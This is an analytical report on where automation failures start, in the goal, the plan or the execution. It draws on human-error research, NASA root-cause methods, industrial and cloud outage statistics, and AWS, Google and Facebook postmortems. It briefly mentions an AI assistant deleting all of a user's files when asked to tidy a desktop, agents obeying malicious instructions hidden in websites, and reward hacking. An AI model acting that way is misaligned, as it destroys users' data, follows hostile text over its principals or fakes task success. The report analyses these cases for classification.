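# Where large automation failures start: in the goal, the plan or the execution

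## What does it mean for a failure to start in the goal, the plan or the execution?

Automated systems do much of the world's computing and trading, and a growing share of its office work. Cloud providers' software shifts traffic between data centres without a person approving each move, and trading algorithms place and cancel orders faster than anyone could read them. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task over many steps, write code, send messages and delete files. When one of these systems causes serious harm, the organisation that ran it often publishes a postmortem, an account of the failure, its causes and its remedies. Sometimes a regulator adds its own findings.

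An automation failure can start in the goal, the plan or the execution. People may have given the system the wrong goal. The system may have had the right goal but chosen the wrong actions. Or it may have chosen the right actions, but something went wrong in carrying them out. The distinction matters because each kind of failure needs a different repair. Replacing a server, for example, does not correct a badly set limit.

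### Three stages and a burst pipe

Suppose a family leaves home for a week in January. They want the heating to hold the house at 12 degrees so that the pipes do not freeze. They come back to a burst pipe and a ruined kitchen ceiling.

Suppose somebody mistakenly sets a heating controller to 2 degrees instead of 12. The controller measures the temperature correctly but leaves the boiler off for most of the week because the reading is above 2, and a pipe in an outside wall freezes. The fault is in the **goal specification**, which is everything that tells a system what to achieve and within what bounds: the objective, the parameters, the scope of what it may act on and, for a system under training or test, the reward or grading rule.

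In another case, the family typed 12, but the temperature sensor was behind the fridge in a draught of warm air. It read 14 degrees all week while the rest of the house dropped towards zero, so the controller kept the boiler off. This is a **planning** fault. Planning means the system's choice of actions to reach the goal, including how it interprets its situation, and keeping the boiler off was the wrong choice for the actual conditions in the house.

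**Execution** means carrying out the chosen actions through code, tools and infrastructure. It fails if, for example, a heating controller has the right setting and a working sensor and sends the command to fire the boiler, but a dead relay never passes the command on.

Goal specification, planning and execution are the run-time stages, which follow one another while a system works. A heating controller repeats this sequence every few minutes. An AI agent may alternate between planning and execution hundreds of times in one task.

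*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 65 types of AI agent failure, based on the observation that the same final symptom can originate at quite different points in the work. It places each failure on an axis of stages, which runs from the model's training through its interpretation of the goal, its strategy and its execution to the final answer. A separate axis records the capability involved, such as perception or reasoning. A reasoning failure can occur at almost any stage, so "the AI reasoned badly" does not identify where the failure started, and neither does "the software had a bug".

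### Slips, mistakes and the functions of a machine

The study of human error also separates planning from execution. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, sorts errors by what the person intended. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but missed their purpose, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who carefully applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose has made a mistake.

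A bad plan can also be carried out badly. Reason's 1990 definition of slips and lapses, reproduced on the course page *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, covers failures of execution "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". When more than one stage fails in the same incident, deciding which failure came first requires a further rule.

Mistakes are also harder to spot. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, quotes Reason's explanation that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and people may dispute it even after somebody has found it. In the heating example, a simple check that compares the command with the result could catch a dead relay, but it would miss a setting of 2 because the controller is doing exactly what that setting requires.

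Reason's scheme needs some adjustment to fit a machine. People usually help choose their own objectives, so his 1990 definition of a mistake, quoted in the article *Human Error Types*, covers both the "selection of an objective" and the choice of means. An automated system's goal mostly comes from somebody else, such as an owner, an engineer or a user typing a request. It makes sense to divide Reason's mistakes into goal faults and planning faults, if only because different people have to fix them.

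*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process more finely, into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and implementing the action. Designers can use the model to decide which of these four functions to automate, and how far. A car's collision alarm, for example, acquires and analyses information but leaves the braking to the driver, while an automatic brake performs all four functions. The first three functions belong to planning as defined above, and the fourth is execution. The model does not cover setting the goal. In the heating example, it helps mainly to distinguish a misplaced sensor, which is a failure to acquire good information, from faulty logic in the controller.

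### When a fault acts and when it entered

Run-time stages describe a system at work. A lifecycle stage is the point in the system's history when a fault entered: requirements, design, building, installation, operation or later change. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides that history into a development phase and a use phase, and treats maintenance during use as a further round of development. The NASA Office of Logic Design (2004) lists more places to look for root causes, including requirements, fabrication, testing, shipping, storage and repair. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also sorts control-system failures by lifecycle stage in its often-quoted figures.

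An invented case shows how one failure can fall into different categories on the two scales. A town's water tank has a controller whose only job is to keep the level below four metres. One night, as the level nears the limit, the controller reads it correctly and sends the command to shut the inlet valve, early enough for any ordinary valve. This valve takes ninety seconds to close, and the tank overflows into an electrical room. At run time this is an execution failure, because the goal and the decision were right but the action came too late. On the lifecycle scale it is a requirements fault, because the engineers who ordered the valve specified its diameter and pressure rating but not how fast it had to close, and the supplier delivered what they asked for. Both classifications are correct, so it makes no sense to compare one study's "execution failures" with another study's "requirements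 failures" as if they were rival categories.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "specification". Engineers use it to mean the description of what a system has to do, which builders work from. Avižienis and colleagues call it a specification fault when a system meets that description but its users still find the result unacceptable. The slow valve is a specification fault in this sense.

AI researchers mostly use "specification" for the objective that people give to the system itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the *Model Spec* as covering, among other things, conflicting instructions, the bounds in which a model operates and its default behaviour. A scoring rule that a system can satisfy without doing the real task is also a specification problem in this sense. Researchers call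 the result reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

A rough way to tell requirements from a goal specification is by who or what uses them. Builders use requirements before the system exists. The running system depends on its goal specification, which it receives through its settings, instructions or training.

### First fault, trigger, amplifier

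A fault can sit in a system for years without effect. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system that may or may not be visible from outside. For example, if a relay in a heating system burns out in October and the autumn is mild, the fault can go unnoticed until someone needs the boiler.

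The **first fault** is the earliest departure from what people intended that was necessary for the failure to happen as it did. In this version, it is the dead relay. The **trigger** is the event that activates a fault already present, here the January frost. An **amplifier** is a condition that makes the harm larger or longer but did not start it. Here it is the water main, which the family had left open, so water ran through the ceiling for four days.

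People easily mistake the trigger for the first fault because the trigger comes last and is easy to remember. An engineer who types a routine command a minute before an outage looks like its cause, even if the command was correct and the bug had been in the software for months.

Circumstances that amplify an error's harm can also mislead people about how big the error was. Reason contrasts switching on the kettle instead of the toaster, which is mildly embarrassing, with working a control wrongly at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986. He calls both actions slips, and says the one at Chernobyl was necessary for the explosion but not sufficient by itself. Circumstances largely determine how much harm a slip does, but Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a terrible accident must have a monumental blunder behind it.

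### Four questions and a test

These terms give four questions to ask of any incident. The answers below are for the dead relay.

1. What was the first fault? The relay. It is an execution fault at run time, and on the lifecycle scale it entered during operation.
2. What triggered it? The first hard frost.
3. What let it grow? An open water main, with nobody at home to hear the water.
4. What could have caught it? A trial run of the heating before the family left. So could a frost thermostat with its own wire to the boiler, which fires it below five degrees regardless of the controller.

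The frost thermostat is an example of a hard limit, an automatic bound on actions that holds whatever the system has decided. Other examples are a cap on a trading firm's exposure and a denied permission on a computer.

Investigators use a counterfactual test to decide what counts as a cause. They ask whether correcting one element alone would have prevented the harm. In the procedure described in NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), analysts draw a tree of all the events, conditions and failed safeguards that might have led to the accident. For each one, they ask whether the accident would still have happened if that element had been corrected. If not, the element stays on the tree as a cause. Otherwise, they remove it or keep it in dotted lines as a "contributing factor", which NASA's mishap investigation rules (2017) define as something whose removal alone would not have prevented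 the occurrence. Analysts may mark a cause as "probable" when the evidence is incomplete, perhaps because the accident destroyed it.

A failure usually has several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it. In one of NASA's teaching examples, a leak of liquid nitrogen damages a piece of equipment. A seal had failed, nobody had maintained it, and nobody had budgeted for writing a maintenance procedure. The equipment was under the pipe because staff had had no time to put it away. The quality inspectors were short-staffed and were checking a different location. Replacing the seal, moving the equipment or catching the leak in time would each have prevented the damage. NASA expects an accident to have several root causes, and some safety researchers go further and object to naming any single cause at all.

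The burst pipe also had several causes, since a working relay, a mild week, a frost thermostat or some insulation would each have kept it whole. So we can use the test to identify causes, but not to pick out the first fault. For that we need to know the order of events and what people intended. A frost is not a departure from anybody's intentions. Nor, usually, is a small maintenance budget, which may be a bad decision but is still a deliberate one. NASA's analysts keep asking "why" until they reach the organisation, a problem that NASA cannot correct, or the end of the data. The search for a first fault stops sooner, at the earliest point where something departed from what its makers or operators meant it to do.

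The result also depends on how one describes the harm, so NASA's procedure begins with a clear definition of the undesired outcome. Closing the water main would have prevented nearly all of the harm if the harm is defined as "the ceiling came down", but none of it if the harm is defined as "a pipe burst".

Sometimes no single fault passes the test. Suppose the relay was dead and somebody had also typed 2 instead of 12. Correcting only one fault would not have stopped the pipe from freezing, so neither passes, even though together they clearly account for the flood. In that case, it makes sense to record both.

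### Where the borders run

Investigators seldom use the labels goal, plan and execution, so assigning an incident to one of these stages usually means interpreting their findings. That interpretation deserves less confidence than the findings themselves. Applying the labels consistently also requires a few conventions.

A bug counts as an execution failure if it is in the component that carries out decisions, but as a planning failure if it is in the component that makes them, because it then produces a wrong choice.

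A decision based on false readings also counts as a planning failure, even if the logic was flawless. Reason would classify some of these cases differently. In his scheme, a train driver who sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot has made a slip, which is an execution error. That is defensible for people, since the driver knows what a red signal requires. In a machine, however, the readings are inputs to the choice, and in the fridge example everything after the choice worked. The drawback is that planning becomes a rather broad category, covering both bad data and bad logic, whose repairs have little in common.

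A wrong or missing parameter counts as goal specification. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong setting a configuration fault and place it in the use phase. The two labels are compatible because theirs refers to when the fault entered the system, while "goal specification" refers to where it acted.

The border between goal and plan gives the most trouble with AI agents, whose goals often arrive in ordinary language. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop, whereupon it deletes all the files. It lists this under "misaligned goals", together with obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website, and keeps "execution errors" for cases where the assistant understood the task. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* finds the division reasonable but calls "misaligned goals" a bit of a super-category that might benefit from subdivision. Other schemes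 put the line elsewhere:

- *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well language models plan, counts misreading the user's intent as one of six kinds of planning error.
- *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which looks for the earliest decisive failure in an agent's run, puts planning and specification together in one tier. Execution begins where the agent has a plausible intent and, say, clicks the wrong button.

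These are conventions, and no experiment will settle which is right. One workable convention is to ask whether a competent person with the same words and context would have understood the instruction. If so, the system misread it, and the failure counts as planning. The failure counts as goal specification if the instruction left out something that no reader could have supplied. A competent person asked to tidy a desktop would not throw everything away, so under this rule the deleted files are a planning fault, contrary to OpenAI's own label.

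OpenAI's example of an execution error, a wrong medication dosage, is also hard to classify. The physicians in Reason's examples wrote wrong doses both by a slip of the pen and by using the wrong formula, and a reader can't tell which happened from the written dose alone.

Some agent studies have no top-level category for a bad goal, probably because researchers choose the test tasks themselves and assume they are sound. For *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), three researchers sorted the failures in agents' logs into task planning, task execution and response generation, the stage at which the agent reports its results. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes several similar schemes. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, does include a class for user requests that lacked necessary information. It also uses a version of the counterfactual test.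 For cases where a safety policy or a website's restrictions stopped the agent, its checklist includes the question of whether the plan would have been correct without the block. The choice of categories affects any statistics, since a count with no category for goal faults will show none even if there were many.

Missing safeguards go in a separate column. NASA calls a safeguard a "barrier", which can be a physical device such as a guardrail or an administrative procedure, and places failed barriers on the tree beside events and conditions as possible causes. That suits an agency that wants to fix everything it can. It would not suit a study of where failures start, because almost any large accident has some absent safeguard that passes the counterfactual test, and "nobody had fitted a limit" would become the origin of nearly every failure. The absent frost thermostat therefore belongs under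 the fourth question, and the relay remains the first fault. If a system has a setting for its maximum exposure and somebody leaves it blank or enters the wrong figure, the missing or wrong parameter is a fault of goal specification, but if nobody ever built such a limit, it is a missing safeguard.

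## What did earlier counts of industrial and software failures find?

Engineers and researchers have counted the causes of past failures several times. They traced failures in factories and spacecraft mostly to requirements, and failures in internet services to software bugs, wrong settings and changes to running systems. Much of the difference comes from how they counted.

### Thirty-four incidents in British industry

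Safety engineers still quote a count from *Out of control*, a booklet by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) about control systems, the sensors, logic and switches that run a machine or a plant. HSE revised the references and some of the guidance for the 2003 edition but kept the incident analysis from 1995.

The booklet covers 34 incidents and describes 12 in detail, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, an acid spill and a drilling rig that tilted. HSE assigned each incident a primary cause and sorted the causes by lifecycle stage. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade press notice, gives the percentage for each stage, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

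| Where the primary cause entered | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FM Link concludes that about three-fifths of failures are already in the system before operation begins. That figure is the sum of the shares for specification and design. Installation and commissioning (checking and starting up new equipment on site) also come before operation, and including their two incidents raises the share to nearly two-thirds.

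Even if HSE had drawn its 34 incidents at random, the 95% confidence interval around that 44% (15 incidents) would run from about 29% to 61%. HSE probably didn't draw them at random, because the booklet's main purpose is to raise awareness through cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects, and that favours incidents with a clear lesson. The figures are good evidence that bad specifications cause serious accidents, but rather weak evidence of how often they do so.

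"Specification" is also a broad heading. According to Endress+Hauser, a maker of industrial instruments, the scheme divides it into functional requirements (what the safety system must do) and safety integrity requirements (how dependably it must do it). The company describes the 44% as cases where somebody specified the wrong equipment for the application. That description is too narrow, because a plant can have good equipment and still set it to detect the wrong thing.

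O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter from Trevor Kletz's accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, opens with HSE's finding about specification and gives an example that isn't one of the 34. A plant relied on its ordinary water supply for firefighting, and a low-pressure alarm told staff when they needed to bring in an alternative supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high, so the alarm never sounded.

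The first fault was the choice of what to measure. The designers wanted to know whether water was available but asked for an alarm on pressure. The mistaken shut-off triggered the failure, and a fire at that moment would have let it grow into a disaster. Staff could have caught the fault by deliberately shutting off the supply once to test the alarm.

This is a specification fault on the lifecycle scale. At run time it is probably also a goal specification fault, since the alarm worked as designed, though Kletz does not use that label. But the slow inlet valve on the water tank described earlier was also a specification fault, and it took effect during execution, so HSE's 44% is not the share of failures that start in the goal.

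### Asking why three times

Colyer (2017), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, summarises a study that Robyn Lutz published in 1993. Lutz examined 87 software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. All could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Testers found them during integration and system testing, before the software went into use and could cause an accident. Lutz wanted to know why the errors were not found earlier.

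Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely. For example, a programmer might have misunderstood how two components exchange data because the systems engineers and the software team had communicated badly.

The immediate causes of the errors look like ordinary bugs. In about half (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo), the software had the right function but did not follow the requirements for it. In others, the software lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. In the rest, a condition or limit had the wrong value, or the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

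Asking "why" twice traces most of the bugs to misunderstandings. Faults between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. For the other types, the main cause was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. Asking "why" a third time leads to the requirements themselves, because nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a missing requirement.

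Lutz also found that these dangerous errors more often came from inadequate requirements, while errors that posed no danger more often came from the design phase. If that holds elsewhere, a count of dangerous failures will include a larger share of requirements faults than a count of all failures. Nearly all of HSE's incidents were dangerous.

Investigators can find a requirements fault only if they look as far back as the requirements. When Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, reviewed aerospace accidents, she found that several official reports implicated the software, though the investigators had never looked into how it was developed. An accident like that goes into the statistics as a software failure.

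Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a newer count, found a similar pattern in 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams had collected every credibly documented case they could find. Prokop judged that additional code would have averted the problem in 40% of the incidents. Only 16% were programming errors in the traditional sense, such as a mistyped keyword or two processes that interfered with each other's timing.

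Prokop resists calling that 40% requirements faults, even though missing code usually means that nobody asked for it. When F-22 fighters first deployed overseas in 2007, their software failed at the international date line. That failure could be blamed on a missing requirement to account for the date line or on the lack of a realistic test. Requirements documents are seldom so detailed, and with hindsight almost any surprise can be called a missing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, say that engineers of complex critical systems keep discovering requirements after deployment, which makes "missing" an even less exact term.

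### Operators, upgrades and bugs

The computer scientist Jim Gray made the best-known early counts of failures in computers in use. He studied Tandem machines, which were built to keep running when a part failed. In 1986 he attributed 42% of failures to operators and 25% to software. By 1989 software accounted for 55% and operations for 15%. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) cites these figures and examines the causes of failure at three large, anonymous internet services.

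Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of the three services. Most of these errors were wrong settings, and they mostly arose while operators were making changes, such as replacing hardware or installing new software. At the third service, 76% of failures were network problems.

Oppenheimer and colleagues found that hardware and software caused more component failures than operators did, but operator errors more often led to failures that users could notice. One service recorded 296 component failures in seven months, and only 40 became noticeable to users, because spare components took over. Spares work well when a server dies but help much less when an operator edits a file on which the whole service depends. The number of visible failures from each cause therefore depends partly on how well the existing protection handles that cause.

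Oppenheimer and colleagues assigned each failure to the first component that failed. This is close to finding the first fault but not the same, because a flaw can be dormant long before the component fails. Gray had assigned failures to the last component in the chain. Oppenheimer and colleagues say the difference matters only when one failure sets off another, and they saw few such cases. But only a fifth of Gray's failure chains had a single link, so his percentages might have been quite different under their rule.

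Gunawi, Hao and colleagues used public reports to study cloud outages in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016). They searched the web month by month for outages at 32 popular services from 2009 to 2015, and gathered 1,247 news stories and postmortems about 597 outages. They found no cause for 355 of the outages. The most common causes of the other 242 were upgrades (54 outages), network failures (52) and bugs (51), followed by wrong configurations (34) and overload (31). Human error appeared in 14.

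Gunawi and colleagues counted 340 cause labels, and one outage could have several. For a 2014 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, they listed an upgrade, a configuration change, an operator's mistake and a bug. Upgrades made up 16% of the labels and human error 4%, but upgrades played a part in about 22% of the outages with a known cause.

They also labelled only what a report stated outright. If a provider blamed "a configuration problem", they recorded a configuration fault and did not guess whether a person or a bug had corrupted the settings. This keeps their figure for human error low. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) quotes an estimate of 85% for human error in data-centre outages. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, since an estimate that includes any human mistake along the way will be far higher than one that counts human error only when the provider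 reports it.

*Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, draws on a sample of thousands of the company's own postmortems from 2010 to 2017 and separates the triggers of outages from their root causes. New versions of programs triggered 37% of outages and new configurations another 31%. Hardware triggered 2%. The most common root cause was software (41%), followed by failures in the development process (20%), complex system behaviour (17%), poor planning of deployments (7%) and network failures (3%).

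Gunawi and colleagues classify an upgrade as a root cause, while Google classifies it as a trigger. It can be both if the new version contains the bug that brings the service down. But if the upgrade only activates a dormant fault, calling it the cause leads engineers to fix the upgrade instead of the fault.

### One outage under five schemes

Oppenheimer and colleagues describe an email failure that can be used to test all these categories. Engineers upgraded a program that looked up usernames in a database. The new version put its queries in the wrong format, so every lookup failed. The program kept retrying until it overloaded the database, which went down along with every other service that used it. Tests of the upgraded program alone had missed the problem, because it appeared only when the new program queried the old database.

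The researchers called this a software error. The other labels in the table apply each scheme's definitions to their account.

| Scheme | Label for the email failure |
|---|---|
| HSE | Change after commissioning |
| Lutz | Interface fault, with its roots perhaps in poor communication between teams |
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | Software error in a front-end machine |
| Gunawi and colleagues | Upgrade, bug and load |
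| Google | Trigger: new program version. Root cause: software |

All five labels fit. In this report's terms, the wrong query format was the first fault, installing the new version was the trigger, and the endless retries were the amplifier. The wrong format looks like an execution fault at run time, since the program had the right task and chose the right action but sent a query the database could not use.

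Industrial and cloud counts disagree partly because they classify failures differently. HSE classified faults by when in a system's life they entered, while the cloud researchers mostly classified failures by which part failed or what had just changed. Gunawi and colleagues have no category for requirements, and Google might file a missing requirement under "development process failure" or "software". Lutz's method would probably reclassify many of these bugs as requirements errors, but nobody can say how many without the development records.

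The systems themselves also differ in how often they change after installation. A guard on a factory press may run for years much as its installers left it, so most of its faults date from the beginning. Internet companies change their software and settings constantly, and each change can add a fault or activate an old one. The services in the 2003 study fit this explanation, since the one where network problems dominated made fewer day-to-day changes. But it also had simpler software and more spare machines, which could also explain the difference.

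Google gives no figure for how many new versions and configurations went out without trouble, so its count does not show how risky each change is. If the company makes an enormous number of changes, they could trigger two-thirds of its outages even if nearly every change was harmless.

The collections also left out different kinds of failure. Lutz had only the errors that testers caught. Gunawi and colleagues had outages that made the news, and they point out that popular services attract more headlines and tend to publish fuller explanations. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that cloud companies commonly gave little or no commentary on their failures and sometimes did not admit to an outage.

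It is easier to judge how well the old patterns have held for spacecraft than for the cloud. Prokop's incidents run to 2023, and a large share still involve missing code. NASA (2026) used generative AI to extract software hazards from a database shared by several programmes, including the Orion capsule and the SLS rocket, and found that the same types recurred. However, these are hazards that engineers had identified, not failures that happened.

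Google's cloud figures end in 2017, before companies began to hand operational work to AI agents. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services still lack a standard reliability evaluation, whereas two public bodies in the United States evaluate the reliability of cars. Without such a standard, it is hard to tell whether the causes of outages have changed or companies have changed what they choose to publish.

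### How far the counts reach into run-time stages

None of these researchers sorted failures into goal, plan and execution. Prokop comes closest, by recording where in the running system each error first appeared. That was the code or logic in 58% of cases, stored data in 16%, sensor input in 15% and operator commands in 11%.

The sensor cases belong mostly to planning. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's software misinterpreted a signal as a landing and shut down the engine too early. Operator commands are closer to goal specification, since they set what the system should do. Stored data are harder to classify. The Gemini 5 capsule landed 130 kilometres short in 1965 because of a wrong figure for the Earth's rotation. A bad parameter would normally count as a fault in goal specification, but this one was an error about the world rather than the aim, so there is a decent case for calling it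 a planning fault.

That leaves the 58% in code or logic, a category that mixes planning faults with execution faults.

Some faults recorded as bugs are faults in the goal. Mytton, in a blog post on cloud outages, reports figures from a study of Azure incidents in which wrongly set constants made up 7%. Some of those may have been purely technical values, but a constant that limits what the system may do is part of the goal specification. Lutz had a similar category for wrong values in conditions and limits. These errors were unusually dangerous, with a 73% chance of being safety-related.

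Oppenheimer and colleagues had expected to get their figures with a few database queries. But operators often filled in the forms incorrectly, and the entry for root cause could contradict the operator's timestamped account, so the researchers read the accounts one by one. Anyone assigning failures to run-time stages has to do the same, and needs accounts detailed enough to identify the stage.

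## Where did large cloud and network outages start?

Cloud companies sometimes publish accounts detailed enough to show which part of a system failed first. Of nine large outages between 2017 and 2026, five probably began in execution and two began with a wrong or missing input. One began with a controller that misread its own power supply, and Facebook published too little about the ninth to classify it. These classifications are interpretations of the operators' reports, and several were hard to decide.

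### How AWS lost the addresses of its own database

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Late on 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours.

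Programs find a service by looking up its name in DNS, the domain name system, which returns the numerical addresses of machines that receive its requests. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region because it spreads its traffic over a very large number of load balancers, the machines that distribute requests among servers. Software updates the records constantly as machines fail or are added.

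AWS had split this work between two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan listing which of them should receive traffic and how much each should get. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

On 19 October the Enactors got in each other's way:

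1. One Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the plan already in force, which it was. An Enactor makes this check only once, before it starts.
2. The same Enactor then hit unusually long delays and had to retry several of its updates. AWS gives no reason for the delays.
3. Meanwhile the Planner went on producing newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
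4. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan there with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address for the service disappeared with it.

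The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying later plans. Staff had to repair the records by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose two people share a bank account with 100 pounds in it, and both check the balance before either makes an 80-pound purchase. Each correctly sees enough money, but when both pay, the account is overdrawn by 60 pounds.

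This looks like an execution fault. Nothing in AWS's summary suggests that the Planner wrote a bad plan, and even the old plan was presumably sound when it was new. The failure came from applying that plan late and then deleting it. Checking a plan's age counts as execution under the convention adopted earlier, because the check belongs to the component that carries out plans, though it could also be seen as a small decision.

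AWS writes that a "latent defect" triggered the incident. In this report's terms, the defect (an age check made only once) was the first fault, and the delay in one Enactor was the trigger. Many engineers blamed DNS, but InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Yan Cui, a specialist in AWS's services, who calls the DNS failure the first symptom and the race condition the root cause.

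### The other twelve hours

Engineers traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records within an hour and restored them by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes into the outage. The outage lasted about twelve more hours because systems that depended on the database could not recover cleanly.

The first was the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It holds a lease on every server and renews it every few minutes, using a check that needs DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but a server without a lease could not accept new ones.

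When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its staff had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. This was also an execution failure, because renewing the leases was the right step but the system could not complete it in time.

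New virtual machines could now start, but many had no working network connection. The system that sends out network settings had its own backlog, which it did not clear until 10:36 a.m.

That backlog led to a different kind of failure in AWS's network load balancers, which have a separate system that regularly tests each machine and takes unhealthy ones out of service. The system began testing new virtual machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed the test. It removed them, put them back when the next test succeeded, and removed them again. The switching overloaded the testing system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of use. Some customers then had too little capacity for their traffic.

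By the convention for false readings, this was a planning failure. The health-check system carried out the removals correctly, but it should not have selected working machines. Engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failover.

A smaller failure of the same kind kept AWS customers from asking for help. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplies account data began returning invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. The designers had built the site to bypass that system if a request failed, but had not allowed for invalid responses.

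AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised a test of lease recovery and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. For the load balancers, it is adding a hard limit on how much capacity each one can remove when health checks fail. This would help even if the health checks went wrong for a new reason.

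### Wrong and missing inputs

In February 2017 an AWS employee was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. The employee followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than the employee intended.

Some of those servers supported the index that records the location of every object in the region, and others allocated space for new objects. AWS had designed S3 to survive the loss of significant capacity, but both subsystems needed a full restart. Nobody had fully restarted them in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in the meantime. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m.

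The employee made a slip, which Reason's scheme counts as an error of execution. The tool, however, had a fault in its goal specification, because it received a wrong parameter and followed it exactly. Both labels are right, depending on whether the "system" includes the person at the keyboard, but the second fits better here because the subject is automation. It also points to a more useful repair. AWS could hardly stop its staff from ever mistyping, but it could change the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that takes a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

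A missing input can do as much damage as a wrong one. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a reserved set of machines) for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and left one parameter blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the tool then assigned a fixed one-year term, a default that nobody knew about at the time. When the term ended, Google's software deleted the private cloud.

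UniSuper got no warning, because Google's software sent deletion notices only when the customer had asked for the deletion. Backups in the same region and copies made with another company's software survived, but TechSpot reported that UniSuper came back online only on 15 May 2024, after a full restoration. Google retired the tool, corrected the deletion behaviour and checked its other private clouds for the same problem.

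The hidden default was arguably the first fault, although Google emphasises the blank parameter. Somebody had built the default into the tool before the operators used it, and the blank would have been harmless without it. Google Cloud also notes that the operators followed internal control protocols. On the lifecycle scale, the fault may therefore belong to the tool's design rather than its operation. At run time it is a goal specification fault either way, because nobody wanted a private cloud that expired after a year.

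Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 may belong in this group. It began during routine maintenance on the network linking the company's data centres, when an engineer's command cut them off. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, which reproduces part of the company's explanation, says that an auditing tool would normally have caught the command, but a bug stopped it. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, Facebook declined to add to its blog post. So it is unclear whether the engineer asked for the wrong thing (a goal fault) or the software turned a reasonable request into a wrong action (an execution fault).

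The next step in that outage is easier to classify. Facebook's DNS servers were still working but could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew their routes, the announcements other networks use to reach them. The rest of the internet could then no longer find Facebook's servers. Withdrawing a route makes sense if one DNS server has lost its connection and others can take over, but it was the wrong response when every server had lost its connection at once. This was therefore a planning failure, although the outage had begun earlier and elsewhere.

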